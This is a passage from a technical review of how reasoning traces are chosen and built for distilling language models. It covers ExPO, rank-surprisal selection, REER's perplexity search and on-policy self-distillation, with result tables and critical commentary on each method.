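Both are valid. The second also contains a wrong turn, a reason for abandoning it, and a check by a different method, which the answer of £24 would have failed. A check that read "Let me check: 4 × 2 = 8, yes" would have looked much the same but only repeated the final step.

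### How much to write

*OpenMathInstruct-2* (Toshniwal, Du and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) compared two formats for solutions to MATH problems, with Llama 3.1 405B as the teacher for both. Llama's usual format divides a solution into headed steps, many of which describe what comes next. For a problem about the ways four darts can land on four identical boards, the solution in this format has two steps describing the task and the plan before it lists any possibilities. The solution in the researchers' own format starts from the fact that the numbers of darts on the boards must add up to 4, then lists the five cases and counts them.

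They matched the two training sets so that each question had the same number of solutions in both, about 260,000 in total, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Base on each. Accuracy on 1,000 held-out problems, averaged over four runs, was 40.6% with the headed format and 44.5% with the plainer one. The solutions averaged 331 and 237 tokens, respectively.

Toshniwal and colleagues conclude that excessive verbosity hurts, but the formats also differ in layout, so length may not be the whole cause. And 331 tokens is very short compared with the roughly 13,000 tokens per problem that Kim and colleagues' reasoning model wrote. The result is a reason to avoid padding, but it has little bearing on long reasoning.

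Even with worked examples of the new format in the prompt, the teacher wrote 57% of its solutions in its usual format. The researchers reduced this to 0.1% by leaving out the special markers that normally surround a chat model's turns. A comparison of styles is therefore only as reliable as the teacher's adherence to the prescribed styles, which needs checking first.

*Conscious Data Contribution via Community-Driven Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2025) compared detailed traces, minimal ones, and summaries by a smaller and a larger model. The amount of detail made little difference, and there was no clear trend.

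An older experiment found a large benefit from longer solutions. Simonds and Lau (2024), in *REL*, wanted to reproduce the style of OpenAI's o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering. Simonds talked through AIME problems, and speech-to-text software transcribed the explanations. GPT-4o mini and o1-mini then expanded the transcripts, with instructions to add brainstorming, reflection and checks but follow Simonds's approach. If Simonds had made an error, it stayed in, followed by an admission of the mistake and correct reasoning from a published solution. Simonds and Lau removed algebra slips, however, because models in early tests had learned to make similar ones.

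They fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on 100 of these worked solutions, and its accuracy on AIME problems rose from 6.7% to 18.9%. Fine-tuning on the terse published solutions left it between 4% and 6%, even with 1,000 examples. The scores are consistent with three runs on 30 problems, which would mean about 17 right answers in 90 attempts with the worked solutions and about 5 with the terse ones. The paper dates the test problems to 2024 in one passage and to 2023 or earlier, like the training problems, in another. Since o1-mini wrote part of the worked solutions, the student may have gained from a stronger teacher as well as from the style.

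REL itself, short for Reasoning Enhancement Loop, uses reference solutions to produce more traces of this kind:

1. GPT-4o, fine-tuned on the human-made set, attempts a new problem.
2. A verifier that can see the reference solution points out where the attempt went wrong and gives a hint.
3. GPT-4o keeps its earlier working, acknowledges the mistake and continues.
4. If two hints fail, it receives the full solution and must work it in as if it had discovered it.

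GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 12.0% to 22.2% with the human-made set, and to 27.8% after three rounds of the loop. Simonds and Lau also trained GPT-4o mini on 1,000 traces from the loop. It reached 21.1%, well above the result from a STaR-like mixture of forward traces and answer-conditioned second tries.

These results don't really conflict with NVIDIA's. Headings that announce a plan add little besides length, while the worked solutions showed how someone finds a method. But neither experiment separates the effects of these two kinds of length.

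### Whether copied checks catch mistakes

Simonds and Lau first tried prompting models to reflect and backtrack. The results looked thoughtful but contained no real checks, so human editors had to add them. An example the paper showcases has the same problem. After training on 2,000 worked solutions, Llama 3.2 3B was asked how many R's there are in "strawberry". It considered three approaches, spelled out the word, counted two R's, looked again and confirmed two, though the right answer is three. A Llama model without this training gave the same wrong answer in one sentence.

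Counting words like "wait" cannot distinguish a useful check from an empty one. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that a distilled model often used "wait" and "maybe" on AIME problems, while models trained by reinforcement learning alone almost never did. The distilled model may have explored more. But such words are only a surface sign, as *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) notes, and a student can copy them without copying anything else.

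Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied how checking affects a model's answers. They used a language model to find every line of a trace that proposes an answer, and counted everything after the first such line as reflection. In 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, over 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

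If the first answer is right eight times in ten, most genuine checks should confirm it, so the 90% figure doesn't by itself show that the checks were empty. A better measure is how often a right answer follows a wrong one, which Kang and colleagues tried to improve by training. They took about 6,000 problems for which Qwen3-8B had written both a trace that corrected a wrong answer and a trace that only confirmed a right one. They then varied the share of problems for which the student was trained on the correcting trace. All figures are percentages.

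| Share of correcting traces | Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B, wrong answers followed by a right one | Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B, wrong answers followed by a right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.9 | 5.0 | 44.1 | 4.1 |
| 25 | 26.2 | 5.9 | 44.8 | 4.6 |
| 50 | 27.3 | 5.8 | 43.1 | 4.5 |
| 75 | 25.6 | 5.0 | 44.4 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 26.6 | 5.3 | 44.1 | 3.6 |

At least for these two models, students fine-tuned on traces that each contained a corrected mistake were no better at correcting their own mistakes than students whose traces contained none.

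Reflection was still useful as training text. Kang and colleagues cut traces off after each proposed answer, from the first to the sixth, and made a training set of 28 million tokens for each cutoff. Students trained on the longest version scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest, although they saw only half as many problems. Nearly all of that gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points from later corrections. The researchers suggest that students see several ways of solving a problem when a trace contains several solutions to it.

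Their definition misses mistakes that a model catches before it proposes any answer, and checking may help most at that stage. Later checks also have some value. Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first answer lowered its average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%, though the detector that decided when to stop may have caused some of the loss.

*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) helps explain why a solution's form can be useful even if its content isn't. The researchers corrupted the digits in long traces, which can produce statements like "1 + 1 = 3". With 70% of the digits corrupted, the student still averaged 62%, only 4.3 points less than with intact traces. With all of them corrupted, it averaged 2.7%. The student can hardly have learned arithmetic from the 70% traces, so it seems to have learned how a long solution is organised and done the calculations with abilities it already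 had. The small Llama model had also learned how to set out a check, but it couldn't count the letters.

### ExPO's two conditions for a good trace

If the student has to supply much of the ability itself, the traces should suit what it can already do. In the ExPO paper, Zhou and colleagues turn this idea into two conditions. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the current model, $q$ the question and $a^\star$ the gold answer. A trace $c_1$ with answer $a_1$ is a better training example than $c_2$ with $a_2$ if

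$$\pi_\theta(c_1, a_1 \mid q) > \pi_\theta(c_2, a_2 \mid q) \quad \text{and} \quad \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid q, c_1) > \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid q, c_2)$$

The first inequality means that the model is more likely to write $c_1$ unaided. The second means that $c_1$ is more likely to lead it to the right answer. Both compare traces with each other, with no fixed threshold.

The second condition follows because the chance of a right answer is a sum over all possible traces. Moving probability from $c_2$ to $c_1$ raises this sum whenever $c_1$ leads to the right answer more often.

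The first condition rests on an approximation. Let $J$ be the model's expected accuracy over all questions. A small training step of size $\alpha$ on one example $(\bar q, \bar c, \bar a)$ moves the parameters in the direction that makes this example more likely. To first order, accuracy then changes by

$$\Delta J \approx \alpha w\Big[P(\bar q)\,\pi_\theta(\bar c, \bar a \mid \bar q)\,\big\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\bar c, \bar a \mid \bar q)\big\|^2\, r + \text{cross terms}\Big]$$

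where $w$ is the weight that the training method gives the example and $r$ is 1 if its answer is right. The term written out is the example's effect on itself. It is multiplied by the example's own probability, so a trace that the model would hardly ever write contributes little. The cross terms are the example's effects on all other traces and questions. Zhou and colleagues argue that these are negligible, because two gradients in a space with billions of dimensions are unlikely to point in similar directions.

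That is a lot to assume. The effect of practising one question on performance at another is itself a cross term, so if cross terms really vanished, training could never help with new questions. The paper supports the assumption with a lemma about a finite list of traces whose scores have gradients of equal length $\sqrt{C}$ at right angles to each other. In that setting, the inner product between the gradients for traces $j$ and $k$ is

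$$C\Big(\sum_l \pi_l^2 - \pi_j - \pi_k\Big)$$

This need not approach zero as $\pi_j$ does, so the lemma doesn't show that the cross terms of a rare trace disappear.

The argument also doesn't imply that the most likely trace is the best one to train on. Suppose a question has only two possible traces, a good one with probability $p$ and a bad one that always fails. Under the lemma's assumptions, training on the good one improves accuracy in proportion to $p(1-p)^2$, which is largest at $p = 1/3$. The gain is small when $p$ is close to 1 because the model would almost certainly write the good trace anyway.

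### Results against expert-written solutions

ExPO proposes the model's own explanation of the gold answer as a trace that meets both conditions. Zhou and colleagues added a term to GRPO that trains the model on these explanations, and compared this with using expert-written solutions and with GRPO alone. The table shows the percentage of MATH test problems that the student, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, solved at each difficulty level, with 5 the hardest.

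| Model | Attempts per problem | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with self-explanations | 4 | 96 | 91 | 86 | 76 | 23 |
| GRPO with expert solutions | 4 | 95 | 89 | 83 | 65 | 12 |
| GRPO alone | 4 | 91 | 84 | 77 | 39 | 2 |
| No further training | 128 | 97 | 93 | 80 | 42 | 9 |

The source of the solutions makes almost no difference on easy problems but a large one on the 1,324 hardest. Of those, the model trained on self-explanations solved 23% in four attempts, while the untrained model solved only 9% in 128 attempts, so the training must have done more than make the model's existing successes more frequent. The advantage over expert solutions was smaller with a larger student, falling from 6.8 points across all levels for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 3.4 for the 7-billion-parameter one.

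Zhou and colleagues also tried DPO, a method that trains a model to prefer one response to another. Using self-explanations as the preferred response beat using expert solutions in seven of eight comparisons, by 7 to 11 points. They call the advantage consistent, but in the eighth comparison, with Llama-3.2-3B on MATH, expert solutions won by 53.6% to 50.2%. They also point out that when an expert solution is the preferred response, DPO's loss can fall almost to zero after a tiny increase in the solution's probability, because the solution was so improbable to begin with. The training then appears to have succeeded when the model has learned very little.

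The two sources differ in the steps they include as well as in likelihood. Asked for 9!/8!, the expert writes out both products and cancels them in one line, while the model defines a factorial, notes that 9! = 9 × 8!, and then cancels. The self-explanation is more in-distribution, but it also includes a step that the expert skipped. Experiments on deleted steps suggest that the extra step alone could account for part of the gain.

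Meeting both conditions doesn't make a trace valid either. One problem has a box of six cards: three black on both sides, two red on both sides, and one with a side of each colour. Someone draws a card and sees a red side, and the question is how likely the other side is to be red. Unaided, the model answered 1. Given the gold answer, it correctly reasoned that four of the five red sides belong to all-red cards, which makes the probability 4/5. But it also claimed that the six cards have six sides in total, when they have twelve. Zhou and colleagues mark these steps as correct. They defend imperfect explanations in general by arguing that the model keeps exploring through reinforcement learning and so doesn't just memorise them. That defence doesn't cover plain fine-tuning, which involves no such exploration.

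### The same answers with rewritten traces

A cleaner test of fit keeps the questions and answers fixed and changes only the traces. *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) did this with 5,000 coding examples and Qwen3.5-9B-Base as the student. One version of the training set had the original traces, written by a stronger model from another family. For the other, a Qwen model wrote new traces for the same answers in the style of the student's family. The figures are the percentages of problems solved in HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of programming problems with tests, at five points during training.

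| Training step | HumanEval+, original traces | HumanEval+, rewritten traces | MBPP+, original traces | MBPP+, rewritten traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 52.4 | 58.5 | 42.9 | 53.4 |
| 600 | 66.5 | 56.1 | 52.1 | 56.4 |
| 900 | 61.6 | 66.5 | 57.4 | 59.5 |
| 1,200 | 33.5 | 67.1 | 43.7 | 58.2 |
| 1,600 (end) | 64.6 | 68.3 | 52.4 | 59.5 |

The student trained on the rewritten traces finished 3.7 points ahead on HumanEval+ and 7.1 points ahead on MBPP+. But there was only one run per setting, and the scores swung widely between checkpoints. On HumanEval+, the student trained on the original traces was 10 points ahead at step 600, lost 28 points between steps 900 and 1,200, and then regained 31. If we compare each student's best checkpoint, the gaps shrink to about 2 points on both benchmarks.

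Wang also promotes a data service based on the method, and acknowledges that the comparison doesn't separate the family's style from other differences between the traces. The rewritten traces might be clearer, for example, or more closely tied to the answer. The result therefore adds only modest support for a benefit from familiar style.

### Why the likeliest trace is not the best one

A student can learn more from a stronger model's solutions than from its own, even though its own are more in-distribution. Toshniwal and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Base on its own right-answer solutions and, separately, on an equal number from the 405-billion-parameter model for the same questions. It scored 30.1% after training on its own solutions and 37.9% after training on the larger model's. The researchers suspect that more of the small model's solutions reached the right answer by wrong reasoning.

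In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) examined the question on a larger scale. They had 11 teachers solve the same 5,000 mathematics problems and trained five students on each teacher's traces. The strongest teachers often didn't produce the best students. The probability a student gave to a teacher's traces also only weakly predicted how much the student benefited, with an average rank correlation of 0.49 (1 would be a perfect match). For the student Qwen2.5-7B, the most probable traces came from Magistral-Small and led to a score of 47.6%. The least probable of the six sets the paper compares in detail came from GPT-OSS-20B and led to 42.7%. The best score, 52.0%, came from training on Qwen3-8B's traces, whose probability lay in between.

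Yang and colleagues propose a measure that looks for text the student finds unexpected but not alien. For each token $t_k$ of a trace, they compute its *surprisal*, $-\log p_\theta(t_k)$, and its rank in the student's list of possible next tokens. The *rank-surprisal ratio* of the whole trace is

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k \min(\text{rank}(t_k),\, 100)}{\sum_k -\log p_\theta(t_k)}$$

and lower is better. Suppose that after "12 pens" a student gives "cost" a probability of 80% and "make" 8%, with everything else below that. "Cost" has rank 1 and surprisal 0.22, so its ratio is 4.5. "Make" has rank 2 and surprisal 2.53, a ratio of 0.8. A word like "aggregate", with a probability of one in 100,000 and a rank beyond 100, has a ratio of 8.7. The measure favours "make", which the student would seldom choose but already has near the top of its list.

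This ratio had an average correlation of 0.86 with the students' later scores. Yang and colleagues then used it to pick one trace per problem from 33 candidates, three from each teacher. The table gives each student's average accuracy, in percent, on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Student | Random trace | Trace most probable for the student | Trace with the lowest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 70.2 | 73.4 | 78.6 |
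| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1 | 23.5 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7 | 46.4 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 53.3 | 61.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.9 | 28.9 | 34.8 |

Choosing the most probable trace was barely better than choosing at random for most students, while choosing by the ratio gained 6 to 8 points for all of them. The researchers say the measure has no theory behind it yet. It also depends on the cap on ranks, and the correlation drops to 0.70 with a cap of 50. The experiments cover little besides mathematics, and the traces came from forward generation. The ratio doesn't test validity, so an answer-conditioned trace could have a low ratio and still be a rationalisation.

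Other selection methods face the same trade-off, which *MI-Distillation* (2026) describes as a tension between how much a trace contains and how much of it a small student can learn. *LARK* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) favours traces on which the student's training loss falls quickly. In *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026), the student scores the teacher's candidates by how predictable they are under its own model, and the final training set includes only those with correct answers. The student first trains on a few of the teacher's traces to learn the format, because otherwise its scores might mostly reflect how unfamiliar the tags are.

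### Choosing corrections that the student could have made

Probability under the student may be a better guide when every candidate is certain to contain something new. In November 2026, Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, applied it to corrections of the student's own mistakes. Their method has four steps:

1. The student attempts each problem five times. Problems that it always gets right drop out.
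2. The researchers sort the remaining problems by type of failure. The student may keep giving the same wrong answer, give various wrong answers, or fail only now and then.
3. The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, sees one failed attempt and writes five corrections, with a different prompt for each type of failure. It keeps the sound beginning of the attempt and continues from the first error.
4. An answer-match filter removes the wrong corrections. Of the rest, the researchers keep the one whose opening the student finds most probable.

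If $b$ is the beginning of the student's attempt that the teacher kept and $c$ is the continuation, the score in the last step is

$$\text{score}(c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(c_t \mid q, b, c_1, \dots, c_{t-1})$$

where $p_\theta$ is the student and $n$ is the number of tokens in the first eight sentences of the continuation. The idea is that the turn away from the error is the hard part. Once a trace is back on course, the student finds the remaining steps easy to predict whichever correction it reads, so including them would blur the differences between candidates.

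For comparison, Zhu and colleagues trained students on other traces for the same problems. The figures are average percent accuracy on GSM8K, MATH and three other sets of word problems.

| Training traces | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's solutions from the question alone | 75.9 | 78.1 |
| A correct correction chosen at random | 76.6 | 79.0 |
| The correct correction with the most probable opening | 79.0 | 80.0 |

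Selecting by probability added 2.4 points for one student and 1.0 for the other. In repeated runs of the full method, the averages varied by about 0.4 points, so the gain for Llama is probably real. But its size depends on the eight-sentence window, which the researchers chose using the same five benchmarks. Llama reached 77.1% with a two-sentence window and 76.7% with a four-sentence one, hardly better than with random choice. Scoring the whole correction gave 77.3%.

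The prompts mattered more than the selection. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the three prompts with a single one asking for minimal changes, Llama's average fell to 72.9%, lower than when it was trained on the teacher's ordinary solutions. On MATH, the hardest of the five benchmarks, the full method trailed LEMMA, an earlier method that pairs wrong solutions with corrections, by 2.6 points for Llama and 1.8 for DeepSeek-Math. One possible reason, they suggest, is that the teacher produced fewer correct candidates for difficult problems, which would leave fewer to choose from.

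## Gold answers that are open-ended texts

An answer-match filter can check a correction in mathematics because the problem ends in a number, but an essay or a story has no final value to compare. Two good stories on the same prompt may not share a single sentence, and a writer could have reached either of them from several different plans. If a dataset holds only the prompt and one good text, there is no single right plan to recover.

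In *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, Wang, Que and colleagues (2025) get around this with a method they call REER. They assume that the known text is good and measure how well a trace predicts it.

### Perplexity as a score for traces

The measure is *perplexity*. For a text $y$ of $L$ tokens, a prompt $x$ and a trace $z$, it is

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x, z) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p(y_t \mid x, z, y_{<t})\right)$$

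A perplexity of 8 means that the model's uncertainty about each token is, on average, the same as if eight tokens were equally likely. Suppose the prompt asks for a story about a family leaving an island, and the known text begins "Grandmother sold the boat". The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| What the model reads besides the prompt | Grandmother | sold | the | boat | Perplexity |
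|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/8 | 1/32 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 8 |
| A plan to open with someone giving up the family's livelihood | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 4 |
| A plan to open with Grandmother selling the boat | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |

In the top row the four probabilities multiply to 1/4,096, whose fourth root is 1/8, so the perplexity is 8. REER looks for the trace with the lowest perplexity:

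$$z^* = \arg\min_{z} \text{PPL}(y \mid x, z)$$

In terms of Bayes' rule, this score includes the probability that a trace leads to the text but not the probability that a model would write the trace unaided. The score also depends on one particular text. A plan to open with a storm might produce an equally good story, but it would score badly if the known story has no storm. If the known text is dull, the best-scoring trace is a plan for a dull text.

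### The search, one segment at a time

Nobody can try every possible trace, so Wang and colleagues start with a rough one and improve it piece by piece. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, writes the traces.

1. The model sees the prompt and the known text, and writes a first trace in the present tense, as though thinking aloud before starting to write. It considers what the user wants, who the reader is, what to include and how to arrange it.
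2. The search takes one segment of the trace. The model sees the prompt, the text and the rest of the trace, and writes several more detailed replacements.
3. Each replacement goes into the trace in turn, and the search computes the perplexity of the known text. It keeps the version with the lowest value. The original segment is among the candidates, so perplexity can never rise.
4. The search moves on to another segment, and stops when perplexity falls below a set target or the steps run out.

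The prompts also ask for phrases such as "Hmm, maybe" and "Wait, that's a bit". When these phrases ran on too long, students learned to loop, so the researchers discarded traces that had such phrases in their last tenth, along with very repetitive traces.

Some of the known texts were stories from a Reddit forum for writing prompts, where readers' votes served as a rough guide to quality. Others came from out-of-copyright books, and GPT-4o made up prompts that might have led to the books' opening paragraphs. The rest came from existing training sets, including WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The resulting dataset, DeepWriting-20K, has 20,000 traces for about 16,000 prompts, and nearly half of it is literature and the arts.

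Wang and colleagues present REER as an alternative to costly distillation, but it still involves some distillation. Other language models wrote part of the known text, and the final training set of 37,000 examples also includes distilled traces for mathematics, code and science.

### DeepWriter-8B

The student, DeepWriter-8B, started from Qwen3-8B-Base. The table compares it with two versions of itself trained on less data, with LongWriter-8B (an open model for long texts) and with three commercial models from 2024 and early 2025. LongBench-Write tests the writing of very long texts, and HelloBench uses requests from real users. WritingBench covers six fields, from law to advertising, and the table shows the average across them. Language models scored the outputs on all three benchmarks.

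| Model | LongBench-Write | HelloBench, open questions | HelloBench, creative writing | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWriter-8B | 91.3 | 82.6 | 87.5 | 71.8 |
| DeepWriter-8B with the first traces, before the search | 83.2 | 81.1 | 84.5 | 68.0 |
| DeepWriter-8B without DeepWriting-20K | 82.9 | 70.9 | 73.7 | 62.7 |
| LongWriter-8B | 76.5 | 80.1 | 82.6 | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o | 83.1 | 83.7 | 87.6 | 75.7 |
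| Claude 3.5 | 89.3 | 82.9 | 88.3 | 60.4 |
| Claude 3.7 | 97.8 | 83.9 | 93.2 | 78.7 |

DeepWriter-8B came close to GPT-4o on HelloBench and beat it on LongBench-Write. Its 19-point lead over LongWriter-8B on WritingBench is less informative, since LongWriter-8B was built on an older Llama model. Claude 3.7 has the top score on LongBench-Write and WritingBench, but it also judged both.

The most useful comparison is between the top two rows, because the texts are the same and only the traces differ. The search added 8 points on LongBench-Write and between 1.6 and 3.8 on the rest. It also made the traces longer, which may explain some of the gain.

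The third row is harder to interpret because taking out DeepWriting-20K removes both the traces and the texts. The student then has to write stories after training on mathematics, code and science. Wang and colleagues did not train a student on the texts alone.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran that control in *R2-Write* for their own method, in which one model drafts a text, another criticises it, and the trace records the revisions. On WritingBench, Qwen3-8B scored 71.8 before training, 76.7 after training on the finished texts alone, and 80.7 after training on the texts with their traces, so more than half of the gain came from the texts. Reasoning also generally seems to matter less for writing than for maths. Switching on Qwen3-8B's thinking mode raised its score on AIME 2025 from 20.9% to 67.3%, but its WritingBench score only from 71.2 to 71.8.

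Liu and colleagues also tested a REER-trained model, using a different judge. The model scored 73.1 on WritingBench, just above plain Qwen3-8B and well below the 78.8 of a Qwen3-8B distilled from a larger Qwen model. On HelloBench it beat plain Qwen3-8B by about three points. In research reports written from supplied material, it covered fewer of the key points than plain Qwen3-8B (60.0 against 63.8), and its contradiction score was nearly twice as high. The comparison with plain Qwen3-8B puts REER at a disadvantage, because plain Qwen3-8B has had all of its developer's later training, while Wang and colleagues began with the base model.

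### The score also favours copying

In the boat example, the plan that gives away the opening line has the lowest perplexity. Pasting the whole text into the trace would score even better under REER's formula as written, because the model would only have to copy the text, and perplexity would fall almost to 1. REER can only produce useful traces if something stops the search from reaching that solution.

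Wang and colleagues rely on their prompts to discourage copying. Their prompt for the first trace includes the promise "I will NOT copy the solution", twice, and an instruction that any outline should look like no more than a prototype. Their prompt for rewriting segments calls for a draft that is neither too vague nor a direct copy, but it also includes instructions to express specific content and to look for changes that "better align with the Target Text". The search then keeps whichever version predicts that text best, which favours copying. The paper gives no figures for how much of the target text ends up in the traces, so it doesn't establish that the prompts are enough.

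There are reasons to doubt REER. Peng and colleagues cite it as an example of suppression, which removed few of the answer's words from the traces in their own tests. For any given text and scoring model, the trace REER prefers also has the highest probabilistic anchoring, which they treat as a warning sign. Chen and colleagues checked short answers by cutting off the end of the trace, but this doesn't work for essays because their phrases can appear anywhere in the plan.

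Copying the gold answer into the trace probably does more harm for some kinds of text than for others. A story writer has to invent details, so a student model loses nothing by inventing them while planning. But in an essay on a medical question, a plan that gives the right statistic without a source teaches the student to make up statistics. On the benchmarks, the refined traces trained a better student than the first ones, which suggests that the search did more than add copied phrases. This doesn't rule out copying, because a trace that contains half the text in rough form may still teach the student to draft before it writes, which could help.

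### Finding unstated steps in web text

Any document can supply a gold answer, because the text that comes next can serve as the answer to the text before it. *RATIONALYST* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used this idea a year before REER. In its example, Harry Potter uses magic outside school and is punished. The passage leaves out the premise that people who break rules get punished, because readers can supply it.

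They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write such premises, or rationales, at the ends of sentences in the Pile, a large collection of web pages, code and other text. To decide which to keep, they measured how much each rationale $r$ at position $i$ helped the model predict the following tokens:

$$L_i(r) = -\sum_{j \geq i} 0.9^{\,j-i} \log p(x_j \mid r, x_{<j})$$

This is close to the logarithm of perplexity, except that nearby tokens count for more. A token ten places further on has about a third of the weight. A rationale from the Pile was kept if it did not raise this loss. Even this lenient test removed 97% of the rationales from ordinary web pages, but only 70% of those from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. StackExchange supplied about half of the 65,000 rationales that remained. Another 14,000 came from GSM8K and a set of commonsense questions. For those two sources, the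 researchers labelled 100 examples by hand and set a stricter threshold, intended to make 95% of the kept rationales accurate.

Copying was a risk here too, and the safeguard was again an instruction, in this case to leave answers out of the rationales.

Jiang and colleagues used these rationales to train a model to write a rationale for the next step of a solution in progress, rather than to train a student to solve problems. Another copy of Llama-3 solves the problem, and at each step the system picks the candidate that the rationale makes most probable. Accuracy rose by 2.1 to 5.7 points on seven reasoning benchmarks. Leaving out the Pile lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 4.1 points, so web text accounted for roughly half of the gain.

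### REER-PT: notes for pre-training

*REER-PT* (Que, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adapts REER to pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. The method inserts explanatory notes into documents before training begins, and uses perplexity to choose where to put the notes and to improve them.

A sentence may have high perplexity just because it contains a name or a date that reasoning couldn't have predicted. For each document, the method therefore goes through the sentences from highest to lowest perplexity and has a language model reject any that a reader couldn't infer from the preceding text. It picks at most one place per 1,000 tokens. The model then writes several notes for each place, usually of 500 to 1,000 words, explaining in the third person how the next passage follows from the previous one. REER's search refines the notes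 segment by segment, and the method inserts the best one into the otherwise unchanged document if it lowers the perplexity of the passage after it.

Que and colleagues measured perplexity before and after. The bottom row includes the notes themselves.

| Text scored | Without notes | With unrefined notes | With refined notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages that follow a note | 24.8 | 21.9 | 20.5 |
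| All of the original text | 18.7 | 18.1 | 17.7 |
| Original text and notes together | 18.7 | 11.9 | 11.4 |

The paper's largest reduction in perplexity, 7.29, is in the bottom row. Much of it probably reflects how easy model-written notes are to predict, as the researchers acknowledge. The top row is more relevant, but perplexity was certain to fall there because the method had discarded every note that didn't lower it. Only the size of that fall is informative, and about two-thirds of it came before the search. A long note on the right topic might also lower perplexity just by introducing the vocabulary, and the researchers don't compare their notes with ones that do only that.

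REER-PT does more to prevent copying than REER does. A language model checks each note and rejects any that repeats or closely paraphrases the coming passage. But the paper describes this check only for the unrefined notes, and the search that follows is the stage that favours copying. For the finished notes, Que and colleagues measured the share of runs of 13 consecutive words that also appear in the source document. It averaged 0.051%, or about one matching run for every three notes of 700 words.

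That rules out wholesale copying, but not much else. It wouldn't detect a note that gave away "Grandmother sold the boat" word for word, or a paraphrase of any length. A better test would measure the fall in perplexity only on words of the passage that don't appear in the note.

To see whether the notes help a model learn, the researchers trained two models with 680 million parameters from scratch. Both read the same 500 billion tokens of general text. One also read 23 billion tokens of source documents, and the other read those documents with notes, 42 billion tokens in all. (The researchers call the notes sparse, but they nearly double the length of the documents.)

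The model trained with notes did better on all eleven tests of knowledge and reasoning, by 0.4 to 2.1 points. On MATH, for example, it scored 35.7% against 34.2%. The gains are small and come from one run per model, though it's unlikely that all eleven tests would favor the same model by chance if they were independent. It's less clear that the notes' explanations caused the gains, because the notes added 19 billion training tokens written by another language model, and the trained model could have picked up some of that model's knowledge even if the notes explained nothing. Adding 19 billion tokens of summaries by the same language model to the other model's training data would have tested this.

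The notes lowered the model's scores on all three programming tests, by 1.8 to 2.7 points. Que and colleagues found that the model tended to mix explanations into its programs, probably because the training data had prose in the middle of code. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026) reconstructs how a developer might have built a whole software project, including the overall plan, the order of the files and the use of tools, instead of explaining single passages.

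## Giving the solution to a teacher that only scores

In most of the methods so far, a model that can see the answer writes the text that the student trains on. In 2026, researchers tried having the student write all of the text itself, attempting the problem from the question alone. A copy of the same model, with the reference solution in its prompt, then calculates the probability of each possible next token at every point in the attempt, and the student adjusts its own probabilities towards these. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, call this *on-policy self-distillation* (OPSD), where "on-policy" means that the training text comes from the current version of the student.

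A trace written with the answer in view can harm a student because the text is unfamiliar or because the answer has shaped it. OPSD helps to separate these causes, because the student writes the text and only the answer's influence remains. If a model that knows the answer can improve another copy's reasoning, OPSD should be a good way to do it. DAIL's contrastive loss also uses a copy that has the solution, but on expanded expert solutions rather than the student's own text.

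### One attempt at the pens problem

For a problem $x$ with reference solution $s$, let $p_\theta$ be the student, $r$ its attempt, and $p_0$ a frozen copy of the original model. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{t=1}^{|r|} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x, s, r_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, r_{<t})\big)\right]$$

The teacher's prompt contains the problem, the solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. The teacher only computes its probabilities at every position of the student's finished attempt, in a single pass, without writing anything itself. Robert and Qader (2026) show in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a critical review of the method, that training pushes each token up or down in proportion to the teacher's probability for it minus the student's.

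Suppose the reference solution is "12/3 × 2 = 8" and the student writes "12 × 2 = 24. Wait, £2 buys three. 12 ÷ 3 = 4, and 4 × 2 = 8." The probabilities below are invented.

| Attempt so far | Next token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | × | 0.60 | 0.10 | "×" becomes less likely and "÷" more likely |
| 12 × 2 = | 24 | 0.99 | 0.99 | None |
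| 12 × 2 = 24. | Wait | 0.30 | 0.10 | "Wait" becomes less likely and "So" more likely |
| (…) 12 ÷ 3 = | 4 | 0.99 | 0.99 | None |

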